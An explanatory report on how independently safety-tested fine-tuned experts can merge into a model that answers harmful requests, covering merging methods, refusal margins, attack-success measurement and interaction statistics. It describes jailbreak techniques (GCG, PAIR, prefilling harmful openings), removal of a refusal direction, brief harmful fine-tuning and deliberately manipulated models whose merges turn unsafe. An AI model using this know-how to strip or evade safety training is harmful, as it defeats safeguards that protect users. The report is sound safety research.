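# When independently safe fine-tuned experts combine into unsafe behaviour

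## What is merged, and what it means to call an expert safe

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks (the numbers a network learns in training) into a single network, without further training. Developers of language models use it to combine skills. Suppose a team starts with a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trains two small add-ons for it, one for mathematics and one for medicine. The team tests the model with each add-on separately, and both times it refuses the harmful requests in the test. The team then adds both sets of weight changes to the original model and releases the result. It has not tested this merged model, and the earlier results may not apply to it.

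The situation is ordinary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging grew in two years from a niche technique into "a mainstream component of LLM [large language model] development". It costs very little because it needs no training run and, in its simplest form, no data. Firm counts of merges are hard to find. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public model hubs hold tens of thousands, but gives no count to support the figure. The models available to merge are easier to count. The largest hub held more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its operator, Hugging Face (2026), and its users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models and add-ons. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the same hub, lists 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, of which 94,320 are add-ons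 of the kind in the example. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the hub and found that about a third had no model card, the document in which a developer would normally describe a model's risks.

A merge is one model with one set of weights. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) studied a different case, in which a person splits a harmful task into pieces and gives them to several separate models in turn.

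### Fine-tuning, adapters and task vectors

Developers make every expert in a merge from the same safety-trained model, called the base model. They fine-tune a copy of it, which means they continue its training on examples of one skill. This shifts the copy's weights by small amounts, and theVersion that results is the expert. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight, so each expert takes up as much space as the base model. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that is 350 GB per expert.

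Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, tables of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W₀ as it is and learns a change to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the developer sets far below d and k. For example, if a matrix with three rows and three columns has an adapter of rank 1, training might produce the column B = (1, 2, 0) and the row A = (0.3, 0, −0.1). Each entry of BA is an entry of B times an entry of A, so the rows of the change are (0.3, 0, −0.1), (0.6, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine changes. The saving is much greater for the large matrices used in practice.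 For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one GPT-3 expert from 350 GB to about 35 MB.

Developers usually multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which sets the strength of the change. After training, they can keep the adapter as a separate file or compute the new matrix once and store it. If they store the new matrix, the expert runs at the same speed as the base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the technique remains common. The adapters in that paper change both the attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another, and the feedforward matrices, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues changed only the attention matrices. Two adapters for the same base model may therefore alter many of the same matrices.

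Whether an expert comes from full fine-tuning or from an adapter, one can write it as a difference from the base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector, τ: the expert's weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. A merge is then

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

where each λ is a merge coefficient, the number by which the developer multiplies a task vector before adding it. With a single task vector and λ = 1 the formula returns the expert itself. For adapters, the quantities to add are the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. A developer who adds the thin matrices first and multiplies afterwards gets a different model, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, two changes that belong to neither expert.

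According to Song and Zheng, adding weights in this way can give a working model mainly because the experts share a starting point. Experts fine-tuned from one base model stay close to it and to each other, in a region of weight space where the error remains low, and a given weight keeps roughly the same role in all of them. Networks trained from different starting points end up with their internal units in different orders, so a plain sum of their weights is usually useless.

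There is good evidence that skills survive merging, at least for small merges. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. The merged models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate experts, and the best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Task vectors can also carry unwanted behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, the share of its outputs that were toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. A developer therefore has reason to test an expert for safety even when its training data concern only algebra.

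### What three merging methods do to the same numbers

Plain addition, as in the formula above, is called task arithmetic. Two widely used alternatives process the task vectors before adding them. The table shows five weights under all three methods, with every merge coefficient set to 1. Its entries are in units of 0.0001, which is a realistic scale because Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002.

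| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics task vector | 6 | −4 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Medical task vector | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Merged by TIES, keeping the largest 60% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Merged by DARE, dropping half (one random draw) | 12 | 14 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

Task arithmetic adds the columns. The two experts change weight 2 in opposite directions, and the sum of their changes, 3, does not work particularly well for either expert.

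*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for dealing with such conflicts. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest entries by absolute size and setting the rest to zero. With three of five entries kept, the mathematics vector becomes (6, −4, 0, 5, 0) and the medical vector (4, 7, 0, 0, −3). It then elects the sign with the larger total size at each weight, even if fewer experts have that sign. At weight 2, the 7 outweighs the −4, so the sign is positive. If three experts had changes of +1, +1 and −5, the sign would be negative. Last, it averages the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. At weight 1 that is the average of 6 and 4. At weight 2 only the 7 is left, so the mathematics expert's change is dropped. Yadav and colleagues recommend a harsher trim than the one in the table, keeping only the top 20% of entries, after finding that experts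 trimmed this far performed about as well on their tasks as untrimmed ones.

DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = ½, the remaining entries double. In the draw shown, the mathematics vector keeps weights 1, 3 and 4 and becomes (12, 0, 2, 10, 0), the medical vector keeps weights 2, 3 and 5 and becomes (0, 14, 2, 0, −6), and the merge is their sum. The average over many draws equals the original vector, because an entry of 6, for example, becomes 12 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected output of a single layer therefore stays the same too. Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90% of the entries, and in the largest models 99%, with little loss of skill. They also found that the method breaks down when training has moved the weights much further, by around 0.03, as happens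 when a developer continues the original pre-training.

The team in the example ran safety tests on the first two rows of the table, each by itself. The other three rows are different models, which those tests did not cover. TIES and DARE add edited versions of the task vectors that the team tested, and with DARE a second random draw from the same experts gives yet another model. The evidence that this editing is harmless concerns skills. Ma and colleagues point out that researchers built these methods to retain task performance and reduce interference, with no term for safety.

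It is also unclear whether the more elaborate methods are better at what they were built for. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six methods, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, and generally by less than 1% on average. The comparison puts TIES at a slight disadvantage, because they ran it with a merge coefficient of 0.1, which by itself keeps a merged model close to the base model. The results are still a fair reason to treat plain addition as the standard case.

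### How evaluators measure safety

To test whether a model is safe, evaluators send it harmful requests and label each answer as harmful or harmless. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that the model answers harmfully. Ma and colleagues, for instance, use 400 requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators leave the labelling to judge models, which are language models trained for this task.

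The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. Ma and colleagues used two, HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3, and counted an attack as successful only if both labelled the answer unsafe. Llama Guard alone gave attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher. On 100 answers that the researchers also labelled by hand, the two-judge rule matched the human label 84 times. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66, against 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier alone and 0.42 for Llama Guard. Attack success rates from papers that used different judges are therefore not directly comparable. A failed merge that has lost its skills may also score as safe because it refuses everything or produces nonsense, so a careful evaluator reports a skill score next to the attack success rate.

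A score of zero is not a realistic standard either. Before any merging, Ma and colleagues measured rates of 17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Calling an expert safe therefore means that its rate is below some threshold, and the base model's own rate is a natural choice. The number of requests on the list limits how precisely anyone can check this. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a measured rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way on 400 requests and about 11 points on 50, so an expert could be slightly worse than its base model and still pass.

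The requests so far were fixed in advance, which makes the test static. In an adaptive test, the evaluator searches for wordings that work against the particular model. One method, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely when placed after the request. Another, PAIR, has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the answers. Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. On the same 50 requests, Ma and colleagues found that GCG raised the rate of the unmerged Qwen model from 24% to 48%, but that of the unmerged Llama model only from 20% to 22%. The samples are small (the 95% intervals for the adaptive rates run from 35 to 61% and from 13 to 35%), but on the static rates alone the two models would have seemed about equally safe. One explanation, which Ma and colleagues take from earlier work,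 is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The model refuses a plain request in those words, so an attack only has to get it past them. Adaptive rates are lower bounds, since someone with a better search or more computing time might succeed where the evaluator failed.

### The question as an implication

Calling an expert "verified safe" therefore means that it passed a finite test with a particular list of requests, judge and threshold, not that it has been proven safe. Even a model that gave no harmful answers to 400 requests could have a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 0.75% on similar requests (the 95% upper confidence bound). The test also would not show how the model responds to other kinds of requests, or to someone searching for requests that elicit harmful answers.

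With A and B for the two task vectors, the team's question becomes an implication:

If base + A is safe and base + B is safe, is base + A + B safe?

"Safe" has to mean the same thing for both experts and for the merge. If the experts passed a static test, the most we can hope to infer is that the merge would pass a static test too. The coefficients also matter, because the team tested each expert at full strength (λ = 1), whereas developers often merge at lower values. Yadav and colleagues, for example, recommend 0.4 for task arithmetic when there are no data to tune it on. A merge at lower values contains weakened versions of both experts, which the team has not tested.

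A developer would like any merge of safe experts to be safe, because it would then be enough to test each expert once, however many merges it went into. The merging formula does not guarantee this, because adding the experts' weights does not necessarily add their behaviours.

Software engineers have long called this problem feature interaction, meaning behaviour that appears when a program combines several features but that no feature shows alone. Telephone engineers encountered it early, in services that each worked correctly until two were active on the same call.

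## Why two safe changes can add up to an unsafe one

The refusal margin for a single harmful request is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it answers. The margin is positive when the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. A change to the base model's weights is safe for this request if the margin stays positive.

The team's implication can fail because the set of safe changes is not generally closed under addition, meaning that the sum of two safe changes can be unsafe. Even adding the same safe change to the base model repeatedly can eventually make it unsafe. If the base model has a margin of 3 and each copy of the change lowers the margin by 1, the model is still safe after two copies but has an unsafe margin of −1 after four.

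### Accumulation and interaction

Two different experts can exhaust the safety margin in two ways. In accumulation, each expert uses up part of the margin, and the sum of their losses exceeds it. In interaction, the merged model's behaviour differs from the sum of the experts' separate effects. The table gives an example of each.

| Refusal margin | Accumulation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 |
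| Base + A | 1 | 2.5 |
| Base + B | 1 | 2.5 |
| Base + A + B, predicted from the separate effects | −1 | 2 |
| Base + A + B, actual | −1 | −1 |

Both merges end at −1, and in both columns each expert passes a test that records only whether the model refused. A team that had measured the margins in the first column, however, would have seen each expert use up 2 of the available 3, and could have predicted the failure by subtraction. In the second column each expert costs only 0.5. The remaining loss of 3 appears only when both changes are present, so no test of a single expert can find it. (Pass-or-fail scores blur the distinction, which makes it harder to measure than to define.)

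If the merge coefficients are positive and add up to at most 1, accumulation alone cannot make the merge unsafe, because the merge's margin is then a weighted average of the positive margins of the base and the experts. Interaction still can, but the joint loss is proportional to the product of the coefficients, so it shrinks quickly as they are reduced. In the example, a joint loss of more than 2 breaks the merge at full strength, but with both coefficients at ½, it would have to be more than 10.

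Accumulation gets worse as more experts are combined. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and each of seven experts lowers it by 0.5. Any one expert alone looks almost harmless because it leaves the margin at 2.5, but all seven together bring it down to −0.5.

Such failures are possible in real models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes deliberately manipulated models that individually scored about as safe as unmodified ones, but the harmful response rate of their merges rose from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. Because these models were manipulated, the result doesn't show how often ordinary experts fail in the same way.

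### Where the joint term comes from

The joint loss follows from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Write m(w) for the margin at weights w, and w₀ for the base weights. The gradient g lists how fast the margin changes with each weight. The matrix H contains the second derivatives, and each of its entries gives how much a change in one weight alters the effect of another. For the two experts,

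m(w₀ + A) ≈ m(w₀) + g·A + ½ AᵀHA

m(w₀ + B) ≈ m(w₀) + g·B + ½ BᵀHB

and for the merge,

m(w₀ + A + B) ≈ m(w₀) + g·(A + B) + ½ (A + B)ᵀH(A + B)

Multiplying out the last product gives the two curvature terms that the experts already had, plus ½ AᵀHB and ½ BᵀHA. These two are equal because H is symmetric. Subtracting the separate effects of A and B from the effect of the merge therefore leaves

joint term ≈ AᵀHB

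With merge coefficients it becomes λ₁λ₂AᵀHB.

A model with only two weights, u and v, can reproduce the second column of the table. Both weights are 0 in the base model, and the margin is 3 − 0.5u − 0.5v − 3uv. Expert A sets u to 1 and expert B sets v to 1. Each expert alone has a margin of 2.5, but merging them adds a joint term of −3, which brings the margin down to −1. The experts change different weights, so their task vectors are at right angles, but they still interact because the effect of u on the margin depends on v.

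Neural networks contain many such products, because each layer works on the output of the one before. If a number x passes through a weight p and then a weight q, the result is pqx. If one expert adds a to p and the other adds b to q, the result is

(p + a)(q + b)x = pqx + aqx + pbx + abx

and neither expert alone produces the last term.

Within a single matrix, by contrast, the effects of two adapters add up. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) shows that when a merged model receives inputs from the first expert's task, the second adapter adds its own output to what the first expert would have computed. This extra output would be zero if the second adapter did not respond to any of the internal features those inputs produce. In practice the features are too varied for that, so the paper's method constrains the adapter before training to keep the extra output small. In this report's terms,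 the extra output is accumulation, because the second adapter would add the same output to the base model if it received the same features. Interaction starts when later layers process the sum.

The joint term is zero if the margin is a linear function of the weights, because H is then zero. It is also zero if nothing B changes affects how sensitive the margin is to A's changes. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel, but they may not cancel for another request, which has its own H. The second-order expansion is reliable only for small changes, since larger ones bring in higher-order terms. With three experts, it contains one joint term for each pair, and a term that needs all three first appears at third order.

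### Training experts so that the joint term is zero

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned models for which H is zero by construction. They replaced the network f with its first-order expansion around the base weights,

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x; w₀)

and trained w in this formula. The model can still respond to its input x in complicated ways, but its raw outputs are now linear in the weights. A merge therefore gives the base model's output plus the separate effect of each expert.

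The method was tested on CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text, by merging experts for eight image classification tasks. The merged model's average accuracy rose from 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 76.5% with the method for the smallest model, and from 85.1% to 88.5% for the largest. The smallest merged model kept 85.4% of the accuracy of its separate experts, compared with 76.5% under ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining loss must come from accumulation, or from the lower merge coefficients that developers use to limit it, because the formula does not allow interaction between the experts' outputs.

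The same holds for refusal. The first column of the table could occur in a linearised model, because 3 − 2 − 2 is still −1, but the second could not.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that merging can work without linearity. It is enough to have a weaker property they call weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. If this held exactly, a merge of a mathematics expert and a medical expert would respond to any request outside both fields just as the base model does, including by refusing. Harmful medical questions would still be a problem because they fall within one of the fields. In CLIP, the property holds approximately near the base weights and breaks down when the merge coefficients exceed 1. However, the researchers measured it only on images from the tasks themselves, while a safety test uses inputs that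 neither expert trained on.

Some later work develops linearised training further. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Multitask Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2024) applies the idea to parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Linearised training only helps developers who control how the experts are trained, so it doesn't help someone merging adapters from a public hub.

### Cross products from adding the thin matrices

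A merge can also contain changes that neither expert had, simply because of how the software adds adapters. If it adds the thin matrices of two LoRA adapters before multiplying them, the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ join the intended sum, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. (A and B stand for thin matrices again here, not for the experts' task vectors.)

The matrix A determines which input patterns an adapter responds to, and B determines what the adapter adds to the output. The cross product B₂A₁ therefore responds to the first adapter's patterns with the second adapter's output. Suppose the first adapter passes input 1 to output 1 and the second passes input 2 to output 2, both at strength 1. The intended sum does only these two things, but the product of the summed matrices also passes input 1 to output 2 and input 2 to output 1, at the same strength.

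Weighting the adapters with coefficients makes the problem worse. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) analyzes the case in which a developer multiplies both thin matrices of one adapter by λ and both matrices of the other by 1 − λ. The adapters' own products then have weights λ² and (1 − λ)², and each cross product has weight λ(1 − λ). At λ = ½ all four weights are ¼, so each expert has half its intended strength and the cross products count as much as the experts.

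Testing the experts cannot reveal the cross products, even in principle. Reversing the sign of every number in both B₁ and A₁ leaves their product, and so the expert's behaviour, unchanged, but it reverses the sign of both cross products. Two adapters that behave identically in every test can therefore produce different merges.

Whether this happens depends on an option in the merging library. The version 0.20.0 reference documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used adapter library, lists eleven ways to combine adapters. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains which of them combine the thin matrices and which combine the products. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* does the same for the Adapters library.

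| What the library combines | PEFT | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| The thin matrices, separately (cross products appear) | `linear`, `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties`, `magnitude_prune` | `linear` (default), `lora_linear_only_negate_b` |
| The products, exactly | `cat` | – |
| The products, then compressed to a chosen rank | `svd` (default), `ties_svd`, `dare_linear_svd`, `dare_ties_svd`, `magnitude_prune_svd` | `lora_delta_w_svd` |

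PEFT's default, `svd`, avoids cross products but does not return the exact sum. The sum of two rank-8 adapters can have rank 16, and `svd` compresses it back to 8 unless the developer sets a higher rank. Only `cat` preserves the sum exactly, but it produces a larger adapter. Developers can easily end up using a method from the first row. The worked examples in Hugging Face's guide *Model merging* use `ties` and `dare_ties`, keeping 20% of the entries. The Adapters library uses `linear` by default and rescales the coefficients to add up to 1, so two equally weighted adapters get exactly the weights of ¼ calculated above.

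In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the thin matrices separately typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products. *LoRA Merging with SVD* also attributes a loss of performance to the cross products. Neither result concerns refusal, but there is no particular reason to expect the cross products to leave refusal intact, since no training run shaped them.

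### What trimming and sign election can delete

TIES removes the smaller entries of each task vector, assuming they matter little, which may be wrong for safety. Suppose the base model has a refusal margin of 3, and a medical expert's training data included some refusals. The expert's few large changes lower the margin by 4 and its many small changes raise it by 3, so it has a margin of 2 and passes the test. Trimming away the small changes leaves a margin of −1, before any second expert is involved. Sign election can have the same effect, because it discards a small change that supports refusal when another expert has a larger opposite change.

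Trimming to the top 20% does not always preserve even the experts' skills. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged four specialist versions of an encoder built to make decisions in one pass. Trimming to 20% without sign election kept only 31% of the specialists' gains, while sign election without trimming kept 59%. Hitit and colleagues suggest that TIES can also move the model much further from the base model than a plain average does. In a plain average of unrelated experts, many small changes cancel out and the result stays near the base model. TIES removes the small changes and the disagreements, leaving the large changes.

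The evidence on refusal itself comes mostly from merges in which one expert supplies the refusal behaviour. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3-8B before safety training and treated the safety-trained chat model as one of the experts. Refusal is then part of a task vector, so trimming can affect it directly. TIES gave a higher attack success rate than task arithmetic in all three combinations they tried, for example 45% against 38% when they merged the chat model with a code expert. They argue that selecting weights by size misses the ones that matter for safety.

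Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They merged two experts made from the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, one trained to refuse adversarial requests and the other to grade how harmful a request is. The refusal expert had far more training data, and its weights changed four to five times as much. Where the two experts' changes had opposite signs, the refusal expert's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. A merge that combined DARE with TIES refused 85.3% of the requests, almost as many as the refusal expert alone (88.0%). The researchers then retrained the refusal expert on as little data as the other one, which made its weight changes much smaller. The retrained expert still refused 77.0% of the requests on its own, but the same kind of merge refused only 29.2%, about the same as the original Gemma model (28.7%).

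So size can decide whether refusal survives a merge. But trimming does not always hurt refusal more than averaging does. In the second experiment, TIES without DARE kept 69.2%, while a plain average kept 58.8%. The risk is also smaller in the team's situation, because most of the refusal behaviour is in the base model, which TIES does not trim. TIES can only delete changes that the experts' own training made to preserve that behaviour.

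### How much margin refusal has

This matters because there is evidence that safety training often does not leave a very large margin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the versions from before safety training and found that they differed mainly in their predictions for the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Most of the visible safety can therefore come from a preference for certain opening words.

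If a safety-trained model starts a harmful answer, little stops it from continuing. Supplying the first few tokens of such an answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%. Further training can also quickly remove the model's preference for refusing. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. Training on algebra isn't intended to remove this preference, but it would only have to change the model slightly to do so by accident.

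A second finding concerns activations, the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer while it processes a text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse even harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Losing this direction hardly affects skills, so a developer who tests only the skills of a merged model would not notice the loss. When Ma, Shi and colleagues removed it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the static attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy on school mathematics went from 80% to 79%.

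If refusal depends on a single direction, the effects of separate experts are likely to add up. Every expert that weakens refusal reduces the same safety margin, whatever its subject.

Later work has complicated both findings. Training affects how shallow refusal is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 scored 9.0 on its scale after staged safety training, compared with 3.3 after a standard method. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models also still have an internal signal that an answer is harmful long after the answer has begun. The signal is clearest at the markers that open the assistant's turn and much weaker in the words of the answer.

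The single direction seems to be a simplification too. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction). However, strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, and the refusals that remained were mainly of other kinds, such as those of incomplete questions. For safety, the idea of one shared margin therefore still seems a fair approximation.

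Having several independent refusal mechanisms may not make merging safer. Suppose a model has two, either of which is enough to produce a refusal. Expert A disables the first and expert B disables the second. Each expert alone refuses as reliably as the base model, but the merged model does not refuse at all. This loss comes entirely from the interaction, since each expert's separate effect on refusal is zero. The Taylor expansion could also fail to capture it, because the curvature near the base weights may not reflect what happens once both mechanisms are disabled.

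### Why a safe merge can contain an unsafe expert

One might hope that if a merged model passes its safety test, its parts must be safe too. There is a theorem like this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a certain kind of task. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill by its set of capabilities, and what the skill makes possible by the ordered sequences of those capabilities. If one skill can read files and another can send messages, an agent with both can read, send, read and then send, or send and then read. Reading a private file and then sending it is harmful, although neither skill alone allows it, so two safe skills can form an unsafe combination. But if all four sequences are safe, then reading alone and sending alone are safe, because they are two of the four.

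The proof depends on one premise, that the combination can still do everything its parts could do. This is reasonable for skills as the theorem defines them, although in practice one skill's instructions might forbid something that another allows. The premise fails for weights, because a merged model does not contain its experts as parts that could act alone. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* that merging adapters often fails to combine knowledge from logically separate training sets, so a merged model may not even be able to do what its experts could do together.

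A merge can lose harmful behaviour in the same way. If expert A lowers a margin of 3 by 4, it is unsafe alone, at −1. If expert B raises the margin by 2, the merge of both has a margin of 1. A low coefficient can also be enough, since A at half strength lowers the margin by only 2, leaving it at 1. Ma, Liu and colleagues measured such dilution. The attack success rate was 61.25% for their code expert, 21.5% for the chat model, and 17.25% for a merge of the two made with a method called Model Stock. The merge could still write code, solving 47% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 33.6% for the code expert.

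The protection lasts only as long as the merge keeps the same experts and coefficients. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged an expert with its refusals removed into Qwen and Llama models at coefficients from 0.2 to 1. The attack success rate rose with every increase, reaching 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. A developer who raises one coefficient in a safe merge to strengthen a skill, or takes one expert out to use elsewhere, can cause harmful behaviour that did not appear when the merge was tested.

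## How to tell an interaction from the sum of two separate effects

Suppose the team tests its merged model and finds that it answers 27% of the harmful requests. The team can't tell from this number alone what went wrong, because all four situations in the table produce the same rate.

| Harmful requests answered | Base | Base + A | Base + B | Base + A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is unsafe | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
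| Expert A is unsafe | 2% | 27% | 2% | 27% |
| Both experts weaken refusal | 2% | 8% | 8% | 27% |
| Only the combination is unsafe | 2% | 2% | 2% | 27% |

In the first situation, the team would need another base model. In the second, it would have to drop or retrain expert A. In the third, lower merge coefficients might be enough. In the fourth, the team could release either expert but not both in one model.

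To tell these situations apart, the team has to test all four models in a two-by-two test, with each expert either absent or present. This takes little extra work if the team has already tested the base model and the experts, provided that it used the same requests, prompt format and judge each time. The coefficients also have to match. If the merge contains expert A at 0.4, the team should compare it with the base plus 0.4 times A's task vector, not with the full expert.

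If the two effects simply add up, the merged model's rate is the base rate plus the change from A plus the change from B. The difference between the actual rate and this prediction is

rate with both − rate with A − rate with B + rate with neither

Epidemiologists use the same formula for two causes of a disease and call the result the interaction contrast, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. The test has to include the base model because both experts' rates include its harmful answers, and the prediction would otherwise count them twice.

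### The answer depends on the scale

The third row of the table comes from an example with no interaction in the refusal margin, even though the merged model's rate of harmful answers is much higher than the 14% predicted by adding the two separate increases of 6 points to the base rate. The margin is the log-odds of refusal, so a model with margin m answers harmfully with probability 1/(1 + eᵐ). In this example, the base model has a margin of 4 on every request, and each adapter lowers it by 1.5.

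| | Base | Base + A | Base + B | Base + A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal log-odds | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 26.9% |

In log-odds, the merge matches the sum of the separate effects exactly, at 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 1. In percentage points, each adapter adds 5.8, which predicts a rate of 13.4%, half the actual 26.9%. In ratios, each adapter multiplies the rate by 4.2, which predicts 32.0%, more than the actual rate. The same four models therefore show no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the scale.

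This happens because probability changes slowly near zero and quickly in the middle of its range. The first reduction of 1.5 raises the rate by 5.8 points and the second raises it by 19.3.

Epidemiologists also face this problem. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither smoke nor asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people exposed only to smoke, 10.2 times as high for those exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for those exposed to both. Adding the separate effects predicts 30.9, which is close enough to 43.1 that the difference could be chance, while multiplying them predicts 221.3. Berrington de González and Cox note that there is rarely enough biological knowledge to say whether the additive or multiplicative scale is right.

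For merged models, the choice of scale matters most when harmful answers are rare. Effects that add in log-odds then nearly multiply the rate of harmful answers. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two effects multiply and both raise the risk, the combined increase is always larger than the sum of the separate increases. If the base rate is r and the experts multiply it by a and b, the excess is r(a − 1)(b − 1), which is positive whenever a and b are both above 1. We should therefore expect a positive gap in percentage points from two experts that each weaken refusal, and this gap isn't evidence that they do something together that neither does alone.

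The right scale depends on what the team wants to know. Percentage points measure how many more harmful answers users would get, and Berrington de González and Cox give the same reason for using plain probabilities in public health. Log-odds seem better for finding the cause, or for predicting how an untested merge will behave from its tested experts. In the example, a team that added percentage points would have expected half as many harmful answers as it got.

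Some interactions exist on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the scale makes the effects additive. No transformation can do this if expert B makes the base model refuse more but makes the base plus A refuse less. Nor can any transformation do it if neither expert changes refusal on its own but the two together break it, as in the earlier example of two backup mechanisms, because zero plus zero is zero on any scale.

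However, the separate effects must be zero, not just too small for the test to detect. If the base model has a margin of 10 and each adapter lowers it by 4.5, the rate of harmful answers is 0.005% for the base model, 0.4% with either adapter and 26.9% with both. On a list of 400 requests, each expert would give one or two harmful answers and look about as safe as the base model. The result would look like the last row of the first table, although the effects add exactly in log-odds.

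Averaging over different requests can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose half of the requests have a margin of 6 in the base model and the other half a margin of 2, and each adapter again lowers every margin by 1.5. The average rates are 6.1% for the base model, 19.4% for each expert and 38.9% for the merge. A team that converted the base and expert averages to log-odds would predict 47.3% for the merge and wrongly conclude that the experts partly cancel each other out. To avoid this error, the team would need to measure each request's margin separately.

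### How many requests the test needs

An interaction contrast combines four measured rates, and each has its own sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n requests as √(p(1 − p)/n), along with a formula for the number of requests needed to compare two models. His formula extends easily to four models. If their errors are independent, their variances add up to 0.354/n in the example. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 13.5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

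n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.354 / 0.135² ≈ 153

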